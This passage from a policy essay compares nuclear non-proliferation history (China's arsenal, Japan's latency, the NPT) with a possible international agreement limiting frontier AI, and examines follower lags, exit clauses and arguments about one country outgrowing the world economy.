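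These numbers are uncertain. China publishes no total, and Kristensen and colleagues reach 620 only by assigning a large number of warheads to the new silos. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 of the silos, but Kristensen and colleagues found no widespread loading in commercial satellite images. American forecasts have also been far too high before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994, several times the number it had even in 2020. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, worries instead that estimates may be too low, and quotes the former head of American nuclear forces, who said in 2025 that China had outpaced every previous estimate.

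On any of these estimates, China's leaders no longer act as though 200 warheads were enough. That could mean that extra warheads never stopped adding value, or that China's weapons became easier to destroy and it needed more of them. The second explanation has considerable support. *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel 2015) warned that improving American capabilities might press China to expand its force just to keep it survivable. A companion brief, the Belfer Center's *Why China Won't Abandon Its Nuclear Strategy of Assured Retaliation*, identified the same pressure but underestimated the response, predicting only a modest expansion. Chinese experts also had reason to assume the worst about American intentions. Glaser and Fetter (2016) quote their complaint that Washington would not say whether it accepted mutual vulnerability.

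Under the survival formula, a fall in each weapon's chance of survival from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would justify a tenfold increase in numbers. Tripling the arsenal is therefore well within what a country might do if it wanted weapons only for retaliation but worried they would not survive. AI that helped an attacker find hidden missiles would strengthen the incentive to build more. Hundreds of silos also give an attacker hundreds of extra targets, even if some are empty.

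Other details are harder to reconcile with an arsenal meant only to punish a nuclear attack. The Pentagon thinks China is probably pursuing warheads with yields below 10 kilotons for accurate regional missiles, and a country with that aim would have little need for them. The Pentagon also expects China to move to launch on warning, firing its missiles before incoming ones arrive. Kristensen and colleagues reply that the silos and early-warning satellites don't prove such a shift, and that China could have both without changing its strategy. China still promises not to use nuclear weapons first and says it keeps its forces at the minimum level its security requires, but it has never defined that minimum.

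Defense Priorities, an American think tank, also offered a political explanation in 2022. It argued that Beijing wanted to secure its ability to retaliate and to dispel any impression of American nuclear predominance, so that Washington could not coerce it over Taiwan. This aim is still defensive, but it depends on impressions, and nobody can calculate how many warheads it would take to change them.

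China's build-up does not yet look like an attempt to match the US arsenal. The US stockpile is about 3,700 warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026), or about six for each Chinese one. Even with 1,500 warheads, China would have less than half as many as the United States.

### Whether superiority still pays

Some scholars think that a larger arsenal brings advantages even when the weaker side can retaliate. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) treats a nuclear crisis as a contest in taking risks that ends when one side backs down. He argues that the side with more weapons is willing to run a higher risk of war, and so tends to win. He tested this on 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and found that the superior state was more likely to prevail. In a later version of the analysis, *The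 Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, he estimates that superior states are over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals.

Kroenig's argument is consistent with the survival formula but depends on the number of weapons that survive. The chance that at least one survives, *P*, levels off quickly as the arsenal grows, while the expected number of survivors, *ns*, keeps rising in a straight line. A government that would risk losing two cities may not risk losing twenty, so extra weapons can still matter long after *P* is close to 100 per cent.

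Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached the opposite result in the same journal issue. *Survivability Not Superiority*, by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, compares the two findings and reports that in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, nuclear superiority did not make states more likely to succeed. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons add nothing to the credibility of coercive threats, according to a summary on Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog that hosted the dispute. Kroenig replied in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* that superiority matters even when both sides could retaliate after a first strike. The Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn’t Superior* (2023) revisited the statistics of nuclear crises and raised the possibility that superiority is a disadvantage.

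The "ten times" figure is weak evidence, because fifty-two pairings are a small sample, one crisis can supply several of them, and the country with more warheads often has a larger economy and stronger conventional forces. But government behavior also poses a problem for Kroenig's critics. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* cites several studies in which nuclear powers kept trying to make their rivals' nuclear forces less able to survive an attack, which would waste money if the nuclear balance made no difference. Governments do waste money on weapons, though, and they may just want to limit the damage if deterrence fails.

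The saturation claim should be limited to protection against nuclear attack. A modest force that can survive a strike provides most of the available protection, though the necessary size depends on what the rival can find and intercept. It remains unclear whether a much larger force also helps a state win disputes. Even on Kroenig's account, the benefit is an advantage in crises between nuclear powers, which is very different from faster economic growth.

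### China and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

China kept its arsenal small by choice and did not accept a rule requiring it to. For years it denounced the NPT as a way to preserve the superpowers' nuclear monopoly. In 1975, Deng told foreign visitors that China did not advocate proliferation but opposed nuclear monopolies even more strongly.

China finally joined the treaty in 1992 as one of its five recognised nuclear-weapon states, according to the Wikipedia article *China and weapons of mass destruction*. It kept its weapons because its 1964 test came before the treaty's cut-off date. The term *q*(*F* − *J*) in the acceptance test was zero for China, because it gave up no chance of reaching a position that it already held. Article VI set no ceiling on its arsenal. China is the only one of the five that Kristensen and colleagues describe as significantly increasing its stockpile.

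China has never accepted junior nuclear status, so the NPT is no precedent for China accepting junior status in AI. A treaty that reserved frontier AI development for the United States would require China to make the kind of concession that West Germany made, but extended to the technology's economic uses. China was able to live for decades with an arsenal one-fiftieth the size of its rivals' because a few weapons provided most of the deterrence and it was free to build more. With compounding returns in AI, there would be no comparable level at which a country could safely stop.

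## Japan's nuclear latency, and whether AI offers the same way back

Unlike China, Japan has no nuclear weapons, but its officials took comfort in believing it could build them later if it had to. A state that deliberately keeps this kind of latency is hedging. The historian Akira Kurosaki quotes the scholar Ariel Levite's definition, under which a hedging state could have a weapon within several weeks to a few years. Junior status in AI would be much less dangerous if a state could keep an equivalent option, because it could change its mind.

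### What a Japanese bomb would have taken

Japan's Cabinet Research Office, an intelligence agency close to the prime minister, commissioned at least 17 reports on nuclear questions between 1963 and 1970, according to *Deliberations on Japanese Nuclear Policy During the Sato Administration* (Kishi, 2018). Kei Wakaizumi, a scholar of international politics, wrote one of them six weeks after China's first nuclear test. He advised against a Japanese bomb but wanted Japan to retain the ability to build one in case it became unavoidable. He suggested that Japan could demonstrate that ability with civil nuclear power and with satellites launched on its own rockets.

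Three academics and a journalist produced the best-known study. In their technical volume, finished in September 1968, they estimated that Japan would need six years to make a bomb. The reactors at Tokai were producing roughly 100 kilograms of plutonium a year, but it was in spent fuel under international inspection, and Japan would have no plant to extract it until 1972 at the earliest. The designers would also need at least four test explosions, and developing missile guidance would probably take eight years or more. They concluded that Japan could make a few plutonium bombs fairly easily but would find it very hard to build a useful nuclear force.

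The second volume, from January 1970, argued that nuclear weapons would not make Japan safer. Half the population lived in one coastal belt, where even a single hydrogen bomb would do intolerable damage. Acquiring nuclear weapons would also alarm China and make both superpowers suspicious.

Newspapers later presented this as a secret weapons study. Kishi thinks that is misleading, since the agency printed the second volume in its own journal within months and one of its authors published it in a book. He believes the study was partly meant to win the public over to a non-nuclear policy. If so, the group had some reason to emphasize the difficulties.

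In private, Japanese diplomats kept open the option of building nuclear weapons. Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *History of Hiroshima* describes classified guidelines from 1969, under which Japan would go without nuclear weapons "for the present" but keep the economic and technical capacity to produce them. The Foreign Ministry wanted to protect that capacity regardless of foreign pressure, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Decision To Ensure Nuclear-Arms Potential Revealed*. West German papers cited in Kyodo News' *Japan discussed with W. Germany in 1969 possibility of going nuclear* (2010) record that in February of that year Japanese officials hinted to their West German counterparts that Japan might build a bomb, and sought their support. The Japanese officials expected that "abnormal circumstances" might arise 10 to 15 years after signing, for example if the United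 States reached an agreement with China on nuclear weapons. Japan's Foreign Ministry investigated decades later and could not rule out that its officials had made some of these remarks.

### Joining with a way out

Japan's government wanted the NPT to have a time limit because, according to a Foreign Ministry memorandum of December 1966, Japan might want to change its policy later. Takeda's *Japan and the Creation of the NPT Regime* follows the argument from that memorandum through ten years of ministry documents. Much of the argument resembled the West German dispute. Japanese manufacturers feared that inspectors would leak industrial secrets, and officials refused to accept harsher inspections than Euratom's members faced. In September 1969 the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, pressed Japan to join. Foreign Minister Kiichi Aichi replied that Japan could make nuclear weapons but that its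 people were resolved not to, according to The Japan Times' *Japan opted out of nukes in 69* (2007).

Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on 3 February 1970 but did not ratify it until 8 June 1976. In 1974, the Japanese Foreign Ministry compiled the arguments in a table, *Outline of Arguments For and Against Japan's NPT Ratification*. Opponents said Japan would lose its free hand to acquire nuclear weapons, and the Communist Party said the treaty would perpetuate "subordination to the United States". Supporters answered that the free hand was "nothing more than an illusion".

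The Japanese Foreign Ministry's internal case for ratifying, *On Japan's Ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (1975), was more careful. It ruled out nuclear arms for the near future but conceded that nobody could be sure about the long term. It noted that Japan could withdraw under Article X if it ever found that it could not be secure without them. The paper also noted that most of Japan's enriched uranium came from the United States, whose contracts since 1971 had allowed Washington to stop deliveries that conflicted with its treaty duties.

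Joining the treaty therefore protected the civil industry that any later weapons programme would have depended on. The value of the exit option, *X* in the acceptance test, was probably larger for Japan inside the treaty than it would have been after years outside it with an uncertain fuel supply.

### Japan and South Korea today

By 1996 Japan was the only state without nuclear weapons that operated both enrichment and reprocessing plants (Kitamura, *Japan's Plutonium Program*, 1996). Either kind of plant can in principle produce material for a bomb. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from spent fuel, and the Japan Atomic Energy Commission says that recycling this plutonium in reactors is still basic policy.

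Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). Only 9.9 tonnes were in the country, while Britain held 21.7 tonnes and France 12.8. Japan neither separated nor used any plutonium during the year, but its domestic stock grew by 1.3 tonnes because finished reactor fuel arrived from France.

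The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so by that measure Japan's domestic stock would make more than 1,200. But this is civil plutonium, which is harder to use in a weapon, and some of it is inside fuel assemblies. Inspectors monitor all of it, and in June 2026 the agency reported no sign that Japan had diverted any.

Estimates of how long Japan would need to build a nuclear weapon vary widely. Joe Biden, then American vice-president, said in 2016 that Japan could go nuclear "virtually overnight". In 2006 the newspaper Sankei reported that an internal government document estimated a prototype warhead would take three to five years. The estimates differ partly because a crude device, a warhead small enough for a missile and a force that could survive an attack are very different goals. They also tend to assume that the government has already decided to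 proceed. Samuels and Schoff, who have studied Japan's nuclear hedge, quote the political scientist Llewelyn Hughes, who rejects the word "hedging" but thinks the formal barriers to a Japanese bomb are "surmountable".

South Korea is now trying to obtain some of what Japan has. It runs many reactors but needs American consent to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel covered by the two countries' nuclear agreement. In November 2025 the United States said it would support a process that could lead to enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes. The first talks took place on 2 and 3 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US, South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks*. Seoul called its request "purely for civilian and commercial purposes" and kept it separate from its plan for nuclear-powered submarines.

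By July the talks were going much more slowly than expected, the South Korean news agency Newspim reported. In late October an American official still saw opportunities for cooperation but said there were "a lot of issues" to work through, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*. Whatever Seoul intends, an enrichment plant would reduce the time South Korea would need to build a weapon, which is one reason an ally might hesitate. South Korea's difficulty also shows that NPT membership doesn't guarantee latency. Japan built its plants decades ago, and a state that asks later may be vetoed by its supplier.

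### Why latency lasts, and what it can buy

Japan's nuclear latency has lasted mainly because the requirements for a destructive bomb don't rise as American or Russian warheads improve. A plutonium bomb of 1945 design would still destroy a city, though better surveillance and missile defence can make it harder to deliver.

Plutonium also lasts a long time in storage. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, the country's reprocessing and fuel-fabrication plants held about 7.7 tonnes at the start of 2025 and lost 2.3 kilograms of it, or 0.03 per cent, to natural decay over the year. Skills fade faster, and Japan has never had an experienced team of bomb designers. But its civil industry lawfully trains people to handle plutonium, and the basic physics has been public for decades.

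Japanese officials disagreed about whether latency also gives a state bargaining power. Takezo Shimoda, the ambassador in Washington, thought it did. In a top-secret cable, *Issues concerning the Signing of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1969), he claimed that Japan had just won a seat on the Geneva disarmament committee because it was nuclear-capable and had not signed. He doubted that Moscow would care as much about Japan's opinion once it had signed. In its 1975 paper, the ministry argued instead that the threat was useless as leverage because hardly anybody believed Japan would arm itself.

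Japan did gain something by waiting. Takeda reports that the IAEA made significant concessions on inspections, and that its chief negotiator warned of substantial consequences if Japan accepted them and then failed to ratify. Japan's leverage seems to have come more from withholding a commitment than from the possibility that it would build a bomb, and Japan could use that leverage only once.

Later research finds that latency has benefits as well as dangers. In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), the political scientist Tristan Volpe argues that a middling capability is best for bargaining, because a state with too little can't credibly threaten to build a bomb and one with too much can't credibly promise to stop. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Influence without Arms* (2024) presents statistical evidence that latency helps states deter others and gain influence, but can also set off conflicts and arms races.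 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in 2025. Japan has been able to hold tonnes of plutonium without that risk of attack because it is an American ally with a long record of accepting inspections.

### What a state could keep in AI

A junior state could try to keep the ingredients of frontier AI, much as Japan keeps plutonium and trained engineers. But most of these ingredients lose value as the leaders advance, even if the state maintains them perfectly.

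A stock of chips is the closest equivalent in AI to a stock of plutonium. A stored chip still works years later, but newer ones do more calculations for the same money and electricity, and the leaders keep using more of them. A stock big enough for a frontier training run today may be far too small for one in two years. Leaving chips idle is also expensive, so a state would want to use them for ordinary work and keep the right to switch them to training.

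Data centres age more slowly than the chips inside them. A site with cooling and a large power connection remains useful when the owner replaces the hardware, so it could save a returning state a lot of time, though the state would still need someone to sell it new chips.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, don't decay. Nobody can take back a copy that a state already has, so having one protects it well against losing access. The state could also adapt the model or use it to help train another. But the copy falls behind as the frontier advances, and its developer may stop publishing new models. Open weights therefore mostly raise *J*, the value of being junior, and do less to help a state return to the frontier.

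Trained staff may be the asset a country loses fastest. Researchers learn to run very large training projects by running them, which a ban on frontier development would prevent. The best could move to a leading country. Japan's nuclear engineers, by contrast, had a lawful domestic industry that used many of the same materials and skills as a weapons program.

Control of an essential input, by contrast, can become more valuable as the leaders advance, as long as the suppliers keep improving their products. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory that AI processors need. Although these companies don't give their home countries a frontier model, they give the leaders a reason not to cut those countries off.

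Such leverage has limits. South Korea has similar leverage in nuclear power, where an American official called its companies' participation in US expansion "almost mandatory" (Park, 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*), but Seoul was still waiting for permission to enrich uranium. An importer can also pay for alternatives, and most middle powers don't control an input that matters this much.

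### Chasing a moving frontier

If some measure of AI capability doubles every four months, it doubles six times in two years, a 64-fold increase. A state that matched the leaders when it stopped developing AI would have one sixty-fourth of their score when it tried to return two years later. Over the same two years, Japan would lose less than a tenth of one per cent of its plutonium to radioactive decay.

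This comparison probably exaggerates the practical loss, because a system with 64 times the score on some measure is not necessarily 64 times as useful. The number of months a state is behind is a better guide to its chances of catching up. If a returning state is *L* months behind and repeats the leader's past progress *k* times as fast as the leader makes new progress, it gains *k* − 1 months on the leader each month and catches up after *L*/(*k* − 1) months. If the leader has stopped advancing, the returning state needs only *L*/*k* months.

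| Follower's speed relative to the leader's normal pace | Time to close a two-year gap if the leader keeps going | Time to close it if the leader has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Same speed | Never | 24 months |
| 1.5 times | 48 months | 16 months |
| Twice | 24 months | 12 months |
| Four times | 8 months | 6 months |

Followers know which methods worked, can study published research and open-weight models, and avoid the leader's failed experiments. If these advantages make a follower four times as fast as the leader, it hardly matters that the frontier keeps moving. But they don't guarantee catching up. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models will stay about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, which means that China would advance only as fast as the United States. A middle power with fewer chips and researchers might be slower. Compounding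 returns would make catching up harder, because the leader could use its best systems to speed up its research.

The calculation also leaves out the time needed to get started. According to Finke, the fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre would take 12 months to build, and the fastest frontier facility completed so far took about four. The gap would keep growing during construction.

### If the leaders stop too

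Nothing in the table implies that the leader must keep advancing. A limit that applied equally to leader and follower could stop the leader's progress, and even a slow follower would then eventually catch up. This is the best answer to the claim that AI offers no way back.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose such a limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards AI much smarter than humans as a threat to human survival. Their draft would bind every country, including the United States and China, and inspectors would check how each used its chips. These inspections are essential for a junior state because, if a leader kept training in secret, catching up would take much longer than it appeared.

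The limit would have to cover more than computing power. A cap on training compute alone would slow AI development but, as Finke points out, would not pause it, because better data and algorithms would let developers keep doing more with the permitted compute. Scher and colleagues would restrict some research for this reason.

Their rules would also stop a junior state from building its own latency. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The research restrictions would erode its staff's skills, but American and Chinese researchers would get out of practice too, so a junior state would lose much less ground than under a one-sided ban.

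A more serious problem is that if one country left, others would probably resume development too, and the frontier would start moving again. Those with the most chips, power and experienced staff could restart fastest. Japan wouldn't have to win a race like that if it left the NPT, because a small nuclear force could be enough, as it long was for China.

A verified limit would therefore restore most of the exit option for China, which is already close to the frontier. A middle power would mainly return to the position it held before. That would still help, because without a limit the leaders might have moved years further ahead. A limit would also reduce *F* − *J*, the disadvantage of being junior, for as long as it held.

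### Who an exit clause would help

In a paper presented at a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, Finke asks how an agreement to limit frontier AI should end. Finke imagines a cap on training compute among NATO members and China, with some weaker developers remaining outside. Finke also reviews earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and finds that none sets specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly cover what happens if one member wants to leave early.

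The paper judges possible conditions for loosening the cap by four standards, in order of importance: how accurately a condition tracks the real danger, how much sovereignty members keep, whether members can verify that it has been met, and whether it has precedent. No option does well on all four. A fixed end date is easy to verify, for example, but developers could spend the final months preparing to race. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness for AI would track the danger better but is harder to measure.

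Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

The notice period is based on one scenario, in which an outsider that was well behind obtains enough chips to train at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest such facility took about four months to build, so Finke wants members to be free to resume in time to stay ahead. Four months might well be enough for the United States. A middle power without chips, electricity or an experienced team could leave on the same date, but it would have nothing to restart.

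The five-year term would help such a state more, because it limits how long a mistaken decision could last. The NPT's original members had to wait 25 years for a decision on its future. But by the five-year review, the state might be too far behind to benefit much from the agreement ending.

Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. That treaty limited the leading naval powers too, but it allowed Japan a smaller battleship fleet than the United States or Britain. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934, as soon as it was confident it would do better without the limits.

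## The argument that one country could outgrow the rest

The right to leave a treaty is of little use if the leaders' advantage keeps growing while a state is bound by it. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson tentatively argues that this advantage could grow until one country produced more than 99 per cent of the world's output. He wrote the post for Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very capable AI. A country that outgrew the others could dominate them without attacking anyone or breaking an international norm. Davidson deliberately leaves out the chance that the other countries would use force to prevent it.

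### Growth that speeds itself up

Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. If the United States produces eight times as much as Britain and both grow at 2 per cent a year, it will still produce eight times as much in a century.

Davidson thinks this could change once machines can do both mental and physical work. A country can't quickly turn extra output into extra people, but it could turn it into extra chips and robots. These would raise output again, which would pay for still more of them, and growth would accelerate as the economy got bigger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

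*Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)*

where *Y₀* is a country's output at the start, *t* is the time in years and *k* is a constant. The growth rate is proportional to output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose one country starts with an output of 2 and grows at 4 per cent a year, while another starts with an output of 1 and grows at 2 per cent. The larger economy is six times the size of the smaller after 20 years and 26 times after 24. In year 25 its output becomes infinite, so the equation can only describe a period of acceleration that some physical limit eventually ends.

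This is an extreme case of compounding returns, with no equivalent of the small arsenal at which China could stop.

As he acknowledges, most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much. The loop also needs cheap machines for physical work, which better language models alone would not provide.

### Why half of world output matters

The equation models each country as growing alone. Countries that trade grow together, so their growth depends on the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded with one another, their combined economy would start about three times as large as the American one and grow faster.

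Davidson concludes that the argument works only if a single country produces more than 50 per cent of world output. Such a country could refuse to trade and still outgrow the rest, so it could also demand favourable terms for trading.

He points to Britain as evidence that a country could get there. Its share of world output rose from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. Applying the same eightfold increase to the ratio of American output to everyone else's takes it from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives the United States about 70 per cent of the total. The same calculation gives China two-thirds.

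Britain's rise only weakly supports these figures. It took four centuries, and much of that time had passed before the Industrial Revolution began. Britain also started with almost none of the world's output, whereas a country that already produces a quarter of it has to outgrow much larger competitors to reach a majority. Britain's lead did not last, partly because other countries copied its methods.

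An alliance could more plausibly outgrow the rest of the world than a single country could, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. Admission to that alliance would then matter a great deal to a middle power such as Germany or South Korea.

Even a country with most of the world's output would depend on others for some essential goods. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could replace the company's chip-making machines. Davidson replies that if a sudden break in trade cut every country's output to a third, a leader with more than half of the world's output would still have more than half, and fast growth would soon make up the loss. He adds that the leader could also withdraw from trade gradually. But his argument about a sudden break assumes that it would hurt every country equally. A leader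 whose growth depended on new chips could easily lose more than its former trading partners.

Davidson also considers whether members of a winning bloc would hesitate for fear of being outgrown next. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. He thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. This argument is convincing for a country but less so for an alliance, because a junior ally would have to trust a promise from partners who would later be strong enough to break it.

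### Copying, and what it would take to stop it

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is diffusion, the spread of a technology to countries that didn't develop it. Followers can copy discoveries that the leader had to make, as Japan and China did during decades of catch-up growth. Davidson notes that OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early reasoning model, made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Followers can also train their own models on the answers of a model they rent, or take apart a robot they buy.

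A government could try to prevent this, but it would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. An American company profits from selling advanced machinery to a German one. Germany also learns how to make the machinery, which reduces America's future share of world output, but the seller doesn't bear that loss. Banning the sale would make the United States poorer in the short run, and Chinese companies might take the customers.

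Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to block diffusion. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends its chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power in the United States might also attempt it.

But copying could fail even if nobody blocked it. If AI made the leader's research a hundred times faster while engineers elsewhere still needed months to understand a new product, their copy would be obsolete before they could sell it. Davidson expects followers to have powerful AI of their own, which would speed up copying too. But they would need the leaders to sell it to them, or somebody else to catch up soon enough to supply it.

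An NPT-style AI bargain could provide the concerted effort to block diffusion that Davidson thinks a leader would struggle to organise. If followers promised not to copy frontier systems and let inspectors check, they would be blocking diffusion for the leader. The danger would be much smaller if the treaty limited only the training of new frontier models and left countries free to buy, adapt and copy existing ones.

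### What being behind costs

Whether junior status becomes a growing weakness depends on what happens to the gap. Consider a follower that reaches every level of output *L* years after the leader. If the leader's output grows at a rate *g*, the follower's output is lower by

*1 − (1 + g)^(−L)*

The table gives this shortfall for several lags.

| Follower's lag | Leader grows 3% a year | Leader grows 10% a year | Leader's output doubles every year |
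|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1% | 3% | 21% |
| 7 months | 2% | 5% | 33% |
| 14 months | 3% | 11% | 55% |

If growth is steady, a country that stays a fixed number of years behind another also stays the same percentage behind. The percentage gap widens only if growth speeds up, and Davidson's figure of 99 per cent depends on that acceleration. A country whose economy is 50 per cent larger than another's is about 14 years ahead at today's growth of 3 per cent. If both economies later double every two years and the lag is still 14 years, the leader is seven doublings ahead and 128 times as large. But for the lag to stay that long, the follower would have to copy nothing useful from the leader for 14 years.

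A lasting difference in growth rates is much more damaging. If two equal economies grow at 10 and 3 per cent a year, the faster one is about 3.7 times as large after 20 years and 14 times as large after 40. If the United States grew at the faster rate and the rest of the world at the slower one, its share of world output would rise from a quarter to half in about 17 years, and to 90 per cent in about 50. The slower countries would still get richer, since 3 per cent growth raises output by 80 per cent in 20 years, but they would lose relative power.

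Catch-up growth closes the gap with the leading country. A country with half the leader's output that grows at 7 per cent a year while the leader grows at 3 per cent will match it in about 18 years, although in practice its growth usually slows as it runs out of things to copy. These growth rates are all illustrative, unlike the calibrated ten-year projections in the IMF's work on AI.

### How far behind the followers are now

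For AI models, the evidence looks most like a fairly steady lag. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into an index of AI capability. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. Finke's assumption of a seven-month lag comes from that average.

Open-weight models matter more to middle powers because any country can download them. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. The gap was eight points on the index, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

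Four months may be too low an estimate of the lag. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag rises to six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for public ones, and the leading companies don't always release their best systems. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, also reports longer lags on specialised tests, with six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven in a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

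Reports from late 2026 disagree about whether the gap between American and Chinese AI is narrowing or widening. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that China trailed by only 3 per cent in October, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The estimate compares models on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, where DeepSeek's latest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best 83.4. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says the lag could grow to nine months. On the Artificial Analysis index it cites, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65.

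Part of the disagreement is about measurement. When the best models score above 80 out of 100, a large difference in ability can produce a small difference in scores. DeepSeek's score was 3 per cent lower than Anthropic's, but its shortfall from 100 was about 14 per cent larger. Inc. Russia reported that in April the US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that an earlier DeepSeek model was about eight months behind, but found it cheaper to use than a small OpenAI model on five of seven tests. The estimates in months therefore seem more informative than the 3 per cent difference in scores.

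It is a little surprising that the lag has stayed steady, because Chinese companies have far less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The essay examines three ways to make up the difference. Poorer companies don't seem to invent better methods faster than rich ones. Copying the leaders' methods helps, but a new training run might take three months, during which the leaders advance. Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, helps most. It might cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, but that probably isn't enough to make up for a tenfold gap.

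The leaders can also restrict distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has strengthened its defences against it, while tighter American rules have made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that China's other strengths can compensate soon. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into enough useful compute. Talented researchers also mostly stay in America. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

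SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows chips and AI, describes a cycle in which one company pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did and close the gap. On that view, a gap that widens for a few months in late 2026 could be the early part of another cycle. It could also be the start of a longer divergence, and there isn't yet enough data to tell which.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

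Leaders could widen the lag by using their best systems in research, and developers' figures suggest heavy use. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its Claude model wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. But faster coding may not speed up the discovery of better training methods by as much, and Anthropic is measuring its own product.

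A feedback loop may also fade. Suppose better AI raises a company's research productivity by 10 percentage points, and the next system it produces adds 8 points, then 6.4, and so on. The total gain would level off at 50 points. If each gain were larger than the one before, progress would keep accelerating. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the same opposing effects of diminishing returns to research and machines that improve themselves.

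*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by two researchers at the evaluation organisation METR and seven other economists, distinguishes feedback loops, which most technologies have in some form, from "self-sustaining acceleration". Acceleration is self-sustaining only if AI systems can keep speeding up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) still treats a possible acceleration as something to forecast.

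Those outside inputs have been growing very fast. World Commerce Review cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 147 in April 2025 to 159 a year later, but companies were adding chips throughout. Such figures can't show that AI would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding chips, so there is no good evidence yet of self-sustaining acceleration.

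Direct tests suggest that AI has so far made a modest contribution to AI research. METR asked six AI models to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from code that people had already optimised heavily. The Decoder reports that the models made only small improvements, with budgets of up to $10,000 each. People had previously made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, at roughly $2,500 for each further percentage point. The test was hard because the easy improvements were gone, but frontier companies face the same problem with their own code. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI judged in April that the leaders' gains from using AI in research were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected that to change within a few years.

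### From better models to more output

Even a growing lead in models might not produce a growing lead in output. Most corporate AI work doesn't need the smartest model, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In July 2026, open-weight Chinese models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. This is some evidence that frontier models have only a small advantage in routine work, but it is far from conclusive because, as Epoch AI points out, most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter.

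Output also depends on factories, materials and workers, and most of these are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI telling German workers how to make robots with German machines. The robots would be in Germany, where they could build more robots and the government could tax the proceeds. It is less certain who would profit, because a single American supplier could charge nearly as much as its AI was worth to the factory, while competition between suppliers would leave more of the gain in Germany. A junior state's output could therefore grow rapidly while much of the income went abroad.

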